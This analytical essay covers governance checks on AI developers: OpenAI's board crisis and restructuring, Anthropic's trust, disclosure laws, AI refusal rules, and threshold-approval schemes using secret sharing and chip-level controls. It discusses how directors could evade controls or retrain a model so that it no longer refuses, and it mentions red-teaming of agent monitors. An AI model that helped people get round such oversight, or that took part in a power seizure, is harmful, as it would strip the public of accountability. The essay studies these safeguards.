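In November 2023, the nonprofit board of the company Altman ran used its legal power to dismiss him. According to Brockman's account, quoted in Fortune (2023), Sutskever, a director, asked Altman to join a video call at noon on a Friday and told him there that he was fired. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that a disagreement about safety and the pace of commercial products was central to the firing. A law firm that later reviewed the firing concluded that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development.

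After four OpenAI directors removed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board.

The board had the right to overrule Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. Employees' power to refuse work protects the public from a would-be dictator, but in this case it protected a chief executive from the board that was supposed to check him. If AI did most of the company's work, a board that the AI obeyed could dismiss the chief executive without fearing a walkout. If the AI obeyed the chief executive instead, the dismissal might have little practical effect.

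### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Its nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, allowed the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. But at the time, almost everyone on the Foundation's board also sat on the company's board, so the directors would mostly be checking themselves.

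Musk had already sued OpenAI over its move away from a nonprofit structure. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

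The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer had compared the restructuring to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, while OpenAI's lawyer had argued that Musk's donations came without conditions. Musk's lawyer told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal.

The court could have removed OpenAI's leaders, but it never decided whether it should. Musk had three years to sue, whereas a promise about who will control AGI may have to last for decades. He could at least bring a case because he had given $38 million. Members of the public generally can't sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, and have to rely on an attorney general to act for them.

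### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to avoid a board that answers only to investors by giving a trust a special class of stock, which lets the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Anthropic tries to keep them free of any financial interest in the company.

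By October 2026 the Trust had the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors. The pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of those four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Anthropic's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Until the trustees filled the vacancy, he would have decided any vote that split the Trust's directors from the others.

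The trustees choose their own successors, but stockholders may be able to overrule them. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority could change the Trust without its consent. This power is meant to safeguard investors, and the required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the worry that it could undermine the whole arrangement. loops found no such power in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

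Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 gave its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust will still elect a majority of the board, and that the founders' votes apply to electing the other directors and to shareholder proposals generally. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the people the Trust is meant to check hold many of the votes needed to weaken it.

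Anthropic's share structure is better suited to resisting impatient investors than to checking the people directing a decisive sequence, who might well be the company's founders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that only one of the company's five classes of common stock is for sale. A new investor would find it very hard to force the company to put profit ahead of safety.

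As far as is publicly known, the Trust has never removed a director or blocked a decision against the executives' wishes. If it tried to, it could face the same problem as OpenAI's board in 2023. The Trust is also a slow check on the people directing AI tasks. The trustees can replace directors, who can then replace the chief executive, but neither step requires anyone to show the trustees a task before the AI carries it out. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance rather than AI safety.

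If the trust could not be removed, five people whom nobody elected would have final control of the company. Letting stockholders overrule them reduces that danger, but it gives the final decision back to people with a financial interest.

### Laws that reach inside a company

Public authorities can check a company only if they know what it is doing. Most rules about AI apply when a company releases a product, but directors could carry out a decisive sequence with a model they never released. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that cover internal use. It requires the largest developers to send a state agency summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

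The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI would also have to help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control. Directors who used an obedient AI to gain power would be overseeing it closely. All five defensive tasks could therefore fall outside the definition, even if the directors gained the power to decide who may build AI.

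The intervals may also be too long. If AI compressed ten years of research into one, as Aschenbrenner expects, three months would bring two and a half years of progress. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. A fine that small might deter carelessness, but it is unlikely to deter a bid for power.

The law's whistleblower protections may do more to expose a plan than the reports it requires, because directors write those reports themselves. The protections cover employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The company must share the concerns with its officers and directors at least every three months, but it can leave out any officer or director the employee has accused of wrongdoing. An engineer in another department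 might not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct. These protections would help less at a company that had replaced most of its researchers with AI, because fewer people would be there to report anything and each might know about only one task.

Other laws have similar limits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but it mainly applies to models that companies put on the market, so it may not cover one that the directors keep for themselves.

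### The White House commitment and outside reviewers

The White House commitment of September 2026 leaves much of the supervision to the companies. Its official title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk.

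The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to study the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the agreement's suggestion that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Trump said he would consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the agreement, and he suggested that about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise.

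The voluntary commitment that Trump and major AI executives signed gives no public authority the power to enforce it. Constitutions usually give someone that power, which weakens the remark in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* that the commitment is "almost like a constitution". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

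The auditors could still help by discovering that an executive had avoided the company's controls, and a board that received such a report in writing would find it hard to plead ignorance later. However, the auditors' job is to judge whether the controls work, not whether the company should be doing something at all. If the directors wrote controls that allowed the five defensive tasks and then followed them, they would pass the audit.

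Some companies have let outsiders look more closely. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Outside reviewers usually depend on the company for access and can't order it to change anything. Davidson and colleagues propose giving auditors much deeper access and sending their findings to several places at once, including legislators from all the major parties, so that a president friendly with the company couldn't suppress them.

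### An AI that refuses

Soldiers and officials can refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power. If AI replaces them, its developers could train it to refuse too. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, regardless of any instruction or argument.

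Anthropic gives three tests of legitimacy. The table applies them to two ways of carrying out the five defensive tasks.

| Test | The directors publish the flaws, share the map and give governments the blueprint | The directors keep the results and present the world with a finished system |
|---|---|---|
| Process: is the way they gain power widely recognised as fair? | Probably, if governments adopt the system under their own laws | No, if they bypass those governments |
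| Accountability: can others check the power and later contest or undo it? | Yes, through the governments that run the system | Only if the directors allow it |
| Transparency: do they act openly? | Yes | No |

The tests separate the two cases well for someone who knows the whole plan. An AI that saw only one task at a time could ask what the directors meant to do with the results, but they could lie, and the AI might have no way to check.

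Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious if it becomes persuaded that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, because someone may be manipulating it. The argument for a small team taking decisive action is an argument that such help would be good. Claude would therefore have reason to refuse even a sincere and competent team if it understood the plan. People who think that only such a team can save humanity would consider this a serious flaw.

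OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is less specific. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and shaped. It won't allow its models to be used for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic life. These principles would rule out many ways of seizing power, but OpenAI gives no test for whether a particular use of power is legitimate.

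OpenAI and Anthropic both want their AI to refuse rather than inform on people. OpenAI rules out whistleblowing as a goal for its models, and Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to avoid reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Davidson and colleagues, however, want AI in sensitive settings, such as armies and AI laboratories, to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Caution about reporting is understandable, since an AI that misread an ordinary request could ruin an innocent person's career. But if the AI only refuses, a director can keep trying without anyone else finding out, unless other people read the records.

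The companies can also rewrite these rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, but the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining through the company's legitimate processes, even when Claude disagrees. This is reasonable because nobody yet knows how to verify that an AI's values are sound. But an AI that accepts correction can't reliably check the people who correct it, because they could train a version that no longer refuses.

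Copies of one AI share the same training, so an order that gets past one will probably get past them all, whereas a commander who persuades one soldier still has to persuade others with different consciences. This uniformity can also benefit the public, since a developer that trains one model to refuse reliably gets the same refusal from every copy. But if someone removes this safeguard, every copy made from the altered model will lack it. An AI's refusal is therefore a useful barrier against a user or a junior official, but a weak one against whoever controls its training, unless changing the model requires the consent of people who don't answer to them.

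### Who checks the checkers

Each of these arrangements leaves the last supervisor unchecked, and adding another supervisor doesn't solve this. If a board checks the chief executive and a trust checks the board, somebody still has to check the trust. Stockholders could do it, but they have their own interests, and so does a government that regulates them.

More supervisors can still help if they are independent. Suppose three supervisors each have a 10% chance of going along with an abuse of power, and any one of them can stop it. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If one of them appoints the other two and chooses people who will follow their lead, the chance rises to 10%. OpenAI's overlapping boards are closer to the second case. So is the oversight committee in *AI 2027*, because the president could replace most of its members.

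James Madison's solution, in the *Federalist Papers* (1788), was to have supervisors check one another, so that each one answers to another. He wanted each branch of government to have the means and the motive to resist the others, and wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A president can veto laws, legislators can impeach a president, and judges can overturn what either has done. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the courts reached conflicting results, but each side had to give its reasons to judges it couldn't dismiss.

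A circle of mutual checks can fail if its members join forces. A company and a government check each other only while their interests differ, and a president who depends on an AI company for growth or military power may prefer to share its advantage. The White House commitment partly fits this pattern, since the president praised the executives' self-policing at the event where they signed it. Madison also relied on voters as the main control, but they can't judge a project they don't know about.

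Davidson and colleagues are hopeful because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful leaders have a reason to support limits that would protect them from someone else. The 2017 emails show this reasoning. Musk worried that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman agreed, and cited the same concern in arguing against giving Musk control.

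The incentive to accept mutual checks weakens as one group pulls ahead, because a company confident of winning has less reason to accept limits on the winner. Such checks are therefore easiest to agree on while several groups still think they could lose.

Even a well-designed circle of mutual checks works only if each member can penalize the others in some way. A decisive sequence could end that, because a group able to overpower every rival could also ignore a court order, a board vote or an auditor's report. Outsiders would then need some power over the AI itself, such as control of the data centres it runs on or one of several keys required to start a task. They would also need to understand what they were approving. If the only AI able to explain a task belonged to the directors, the outsiders would be relying on the people they were meant to check.

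## Whether approval of each task can be shared without stalling the work

One way to give outsiders power over the AI itself is to configure its computers so that no task can start until several independent people have approved it. The directors would still propose the tasks, but they couldn't carry one out alone. The procedure would have to be hard to corrupt and quick enough that the directors wouldn't abandon it the first time a rival came close to catching up.

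### One task from proposal to log

In the third of the five defensive tasks, for example, the AI maps the world's AI chips. The directors would first write a proposal that gives the AI's exact instructions, the data and computing power it may use, when it stops, and the names of everyone who will receive the map. Reviewers whom the directors neither appoint nor pay would then examine the proposal. They might try the task on one small country first, look for side effects such as breaking into a shipping company's records, and write down anything they couldn't establish.

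Seven key-holders from different organisations and countries read the proposal and the review. Those who agree sign the proposal with a private digital key. Each signature covers the exact text, so it becomes invalid if the directors change a word. Once four key-holders have signed, the computers load the task, and they halt it when it reaches its limits. The AI encrypts the finished map, and only a second round of signatures unlocks it, so the key-holders can find out what the AI produced before anyone can use it.

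Every step goes into a log that people can add to but not edit. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. Outside auditors keep their own copies, because directors who held the only copy could rewrite the whole log.

### Who decides what the key-holders see

Each of the five tasks looks defensible on its own, so the key-holders need to approve the overall plan first, including who will use the results, and then judge each task against it. The directors have to ask for approval again if they want to change the order of the tasks or hold back a report they promised in the plan to publish.

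Even key-holders who know the whole plan have less power than the people who write the proposals. Suppose the directors want a monitoring system that exempts their own data centres. All seven key-holders would prefer one without exemptions but think a flawed system is better than none. If they can only accept or refuse, they will accept, and the directors will get their first choice. The worse the consequences of refusal seem, the more the directors can get approved, which gives them a reason to submit proposals late and call them urgent.

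Whoever prepares the briefings has similar power. The directors' AI could write a long summary that contains no false statements but omits the most important fact. Key-holders can protect themselves by proposing amendments, choosing their own reviewers and reading original files picked at random, but all of this takes time.

### Secret sharing

Under threshold approval, an action goes ahead only if at least k of n independent key-holders agree. Cryptographers can enforce this with secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979.

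Suppose the number 5 is the key that unlocks an AI model. Someone draws the line y = 5 + 3x, gives three key-holders one point each, (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14), and then destroys the key and the line. Any two key-holders can draw the line through their points and find 5 where x = 0. One key-holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require four key-holders instead of two, the points must come from a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

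Once four people combine their shares, though, somebody has the complete key and could use it again without asking. For repeated approvals, it is safer for each key-holder to use their share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into a valid signature, and the complete key never exists in one place.

### Seven key-holders

Suppose that each of the seven key-holders has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a good task or being absent when it comes up. If they are independent, the chance that corrupt key-holders alone can approve a task is the chance that at least k of the seven are corrupt:

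P(abuse) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁷⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 7.

The chance of wrongly blocking a good task is the chance that fewer than k people approve it, if each approves with probability 0.8. The table's last column adds a 5% chance that a single pressure corrupts all seven people at once.

| Approvals needed | Corrupt key-holders can approve alone | Good task wrongly blocked | Risk of abuse with the shared pressure |
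|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.001% | 55% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.04% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 15% | 5.02% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 42% | just over 5% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 79% | just over 5% |

Raising the number of approvals required for each task from one to four makes abuse about 190 times less likely and blocks only one in thirty good tasks. A further increase to seven stops most of the work to remove a risk that was already tiny.

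A long sequence of tasks raises the risk from absence more than the risk from corruption. A corrupt key-holder probably stays corrupt, so the 0.27% applies once to the group rather than separately to each task. New absences can occur with each task, so with four approvals needed, the chance that the group wrongly blocks at least one task is about 16% over five tasks and about 97% over a hundred. If people were merely ill or travelling, the directors can ask again about a blocked task the following week, and the chance of failing twice in a row is about 0.1%.

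The shared pressure, which might be a government with power over all seven key-holders or a false report they all believe, matters more than any of this. If it has a 5% chance of occurring, the risk of abuse exceeds 5% under every rule, because extra signatures don't help when the same thing has compromised everyone who signs. With four approvals required, halving that chance cuts the total risk from 5.3% to 2.8%, whereas requiring all seven would barely reduce it. So once the threshold is about four, finding key-holders with different governments, employers and advisers is better than requiring more signatures. If the directors choose the key-holders, 5% is probably far too low an estimate of the chance of shared pressure.

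### Nuclear weapons and the internet's root key

American nuclear forces have long relied on two-person rules. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the Air Force wants to prevent anyone acting alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing anything unauthorized to it. In missile silos, two people have to turn keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

Many weapons also have locks, called permissive action links, that prevent anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Engineers developed the locks in a hurry after President Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons among NATO allies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, the same trade-off as in the table.

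These measures protect against a rogue officer, a thief or an ally acting without permission, but not against the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The crew checks that the order is genuine but doesn't judge whether it is wise. The directors of a decisive sequence would be in the president's position, so requiring two of their own engineers to approve each task would stop a rogue engineer but not the directors.

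The internet's root key is a better model, because outsiders hold the credentials. Computers use digital signatures to check that the address they have looked up for a website is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with this key, at the top of the domain name system. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds the key. The officers come from separate organisations, and none of them are affiliated with the bodies that run the root. Rebuilding the master secret that protects the backups requires five of seven people, each with one share. The policy prints the PIN for the officers' smartcards (11223344), so security depends on keeping the cards apart and locked away.

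The officers normally meet every quarter for a ceremony that anyone can watch. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) announced an April session in Virginia to sign the keys for the third quarter and replace two people who held recovery shares. IANA broadcast it live and posted the audit footage. The officers have a narrow question to decide. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that the company Verisign prepares the file of keys a month or two beforehand. IANA's policy allows the root key to sign only that kind of record, except when IANA needs to prove that it holds the key.

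An officer at the root ceremony can compare the file on the screen with the file that Verisign sent. A key-holder asked to approve a blueprint for monitoring AI development has nothing comparable to check it against. Every proposal is new, the AI may solve the problem in a way nobody expected, and much of the harm or benefit depends on what the directors do later. The ceremony shows that independent outsiders can reliably turn up and follow a procedure for years, but it is weak evidence that they could judge a plan.

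### Approval built into chips and model weights

Signatures on a proposal are useful only if the AI can't run without them. AI companies already use software to enforce a basic version of this. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls that the company put into use in May 2025, including a rule that two people must authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic had argued in *Frontier Model Security* that two-party control should cover every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. This protects the company from a dishonest employee, but it doesn't protect the public from the company itself.

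Organisations have so far tested shared control only in small trials. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports one by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. Anthropic supplied a model and the institute supplied test questions about biology. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, so that neither side could see the other's material. After the setup, the test took less than two hours. The trial was a single evaluation with an agreed set of questions, and the arrangement would need more work for the largest models.

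Other proposals would build the approval requirement into the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes adding thousands of tiny security circuits to each AI chip. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. They approve further use by signing the number and returning it as a licence, which adds to the circuit's allowance. Every calculation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's ordinary work. The chip stops without new licences, so hiding it or disconnecting it from the internet would not keep it running. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Adding 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

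Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the signing keys, a form of threshold approval, but leaves open who those parties should be. The licences also measure how much a chip calculates rather than what it calculates, so key-holders who licensed a data centre for a week would be approving whatever the directors ran there that week.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could enforce rules, such as requiring several states to approve a large training run before it starts. Opening the case would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

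A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers who should be able to change the rules. In its basic proposal, a small group of major states must all sign each change, and the chips lock if the states can't agree on new rules before the current ones expire, for example after three months. A state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. The paper proposes letting a majority extend the existing rules, but if there are only three states, any two can threaten to withhold an extension until the third gives in.

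The paper also points out that malicious use often depends on what people do with the results of a computation, not on the computation itself. The five defensive tasks have this problem, and a chip can't solve it. A chip could check that four people had signed the mapping task and that the directors were running that exact program, but not whether they would later use the map to protect data centres or attack them.

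Directors with a spare copy of the model could ignore the procedure altogether, so two further ideas concern the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a secure weight module, a device that would store a model and do all its calculations without letting the weights out. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) divides a model among several participants who run it together, and keeps changing the pieces so that those from different times don't fit together. By its analysis, rebuilding the whole model from such pieces would take about as many resources as training it again. A participant who held the only copy of a piece could also stop the model by withdrawing, which amounts to a rule that everybody must agree. The table shows how badly absences disrupt work under such a rule.

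Most of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Gekker and colleagues think a full secure weight module is probably several years from production, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years to make hardware that resists tampering by a state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their chip is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. A flaw found after delivery could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Chips already in use would also remain outside the system.

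US lawmakers are working on a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of checking where advanced chips are, to stop them being smuggled to China. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, also points to working prototypes on H100 chips.

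On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If passed, the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location, but it would not require approval before they can run. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process.

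### When a rival is close

If each review takes two weeks, five reviews in a row take ten weeks, which is more than a third of a six-month lead. The root key's officers would be slower. IANA must be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and five ceremonies in a row at that notice would take about five months. Reviewers can save time by examining the next task while the AI works on the current one, but not if the next task depends on the current one's results.

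How tempting it is to escape the procedure depends on whether rivals are bound by it too. *International Security Applications* has a simple model of a state deciding whether to break an agreement. The state values keeping the present balance of power at 1 and winning a race at W, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability d. If the state would win with probability w after breaking the agreement first, doing so is worthwhile only if W(1 − d)w > 1. With d = 10%, the state would need a better than 74% chance of winning if W = 1.5, but only about 56% if W = 2.

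These figures assume both sides have accepted the same limits. If only the leading project needs signatures, its position gets worse with every week of review. Once staying in the procedure is worth 0.5 rather than 1, a 37% chance of winning is enough to justify gambling for W = 1.5. Shared approval is therefore much easier to sustain as part of an agreement between rivals than as a restraint one project imposes on itself.

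### Emergency bypasses

Some decisions can't wait two weeks. If another laboratory's AI is spreading through the world's networks, the directors may need to act the same afternoon, and any workable procedure has to allow for that. IANA's policy requires emergency procedures in case too few officers are available for a ceremony. If future ceremonies are in doubt, the policy also lets IANA prepare signatures further ahead than usual. This requires approval from executives at the two organisations that manage the root's keys, rather than from the seven officers.

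Executives can reasonably have that power because the signatures still serve the same narrow purpose. In a decisive sequence, the directors already believe they are in an emergency, so a bypass they could use on their own word would amount to having no key-holders. A safer bypass would cover only actions the key-holders had approved in advance, such as disconnecting the directors' own AI or sending a repair to the owners of affected computers. It would lapse after a day, and auditors would hear about it at once.

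Stopping a task should take fewer signatures than starting it, but at least two. With the probabilities in the table, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the seven is corrupt and could stall the work indefinitely. Requiring two people to stop a task reduces that to 15%. If a pause also expired after a few days unless four people renewed it, a corrupt pair could do little more than cause short delays.

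### Reviewers who can't judge the work

Key-holders may sign off on a task they don't understand because the others have signed, and they may stop reading requests after approving fifty similar ones. Gekker and colleagues warn that people who must authorise many actions by AI agents will become tired and approve them automatically. The remedy is to ask for approval less often. A task-directed AI could have standing permission for routine steps within an approved task and stop for approval only before doing something unusual, such as gaining access to a new network.

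AI could also do some of the reviewing, as long as it doesn't simply replace the people. Gekker and colleagues point out that AI systems trained on similar data tend to share blind spots and be fooled by the same tricks, so seven copies of one AI would be little safer than a single reviewer. Each key-holder could consult a different AI, preferably one the directors hadn't built, and still make the decision personally. This may be difficult when the directors' AI is well ahead of all the others, which is when the key-holders would most need help.

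### Design by committee

Soares writes in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* that "design-by-committee" would not go well in practice, judging by how committee-driven institutions work today. He is talking about steering the whole transition to AGI, and his criticism is fair in that context. If seven people from rival countries had to write a monitoring system together, they might well produce one that is full of exemptions and too late to be useful.

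Threshold approval requires less of the key-holders, because the directors design the tasks and the key-holders only accept or refuse them. But the key-holders need some power to amend proposals, or the directors will keep presenting them with a flawed plan and no alternative. As they amend more, they become more like the committee that Soares distrusts. A workable compromise might let them strike out parts of a proposal, such as an exemption, but not add anything. They could then prevent most abuses without having to agree on a design.

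His complaint applies more strongly to research in which each experiment depends on the last. Nobody could run a good laboratory if seven outsiders had to approve every experiment, and alignment research would suffer as much as any other. Key-holders could approve a month's programme with a limit on computing power, but they would know much less about what they were approving.

### Where shared approval is practical now

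Shared approval is practical today when the decision is rare, the key-holders can check what they are signing, and a delay of days does little harm. Copying a model's weights to a new site, starting a very large training run, and giving a new group access to a dangerous model all meet these conditions. Companies could add outside key-holders to their existing two-person rules for these decisions without waiting for new chips, although a determined company could still bypass software it controls.

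Of the five defensive tasks, the search for software flaws is the easiest to share. The key-holders can read the list of software and approve it once. They shouldn't have to approve each report, because criminals might find the same flaw while they were deciding. It would be better to send reports straight to the software's maintainers and require four signatures to hold one back, so that maintainers still get the reports if the key-holders delay. Securing networks is nearly as easy to share, because there is an agreed test and the key-holders mainly have to decide whose networks to secure first.

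The map is harder to check because nobody can confirm that it is complete, but inspectors could visit a sample of sites before the key-holders release it. The monitoring blueprint is only a document, so there is time to publish it and let outside experts look for flaws in it. But deciding which training runs to forbid is a political question, and seven key-holders have no more right than the directors to settle it for everyone.

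Installing and running the system is the task least suited to shared approval. Once the monitors are working, somebody has to respond to alarms every day, often within hours and on incomplete evidence. Key-holders could approve the rules for responding and review the cases afterwards, but they couldn't approve each response in time.
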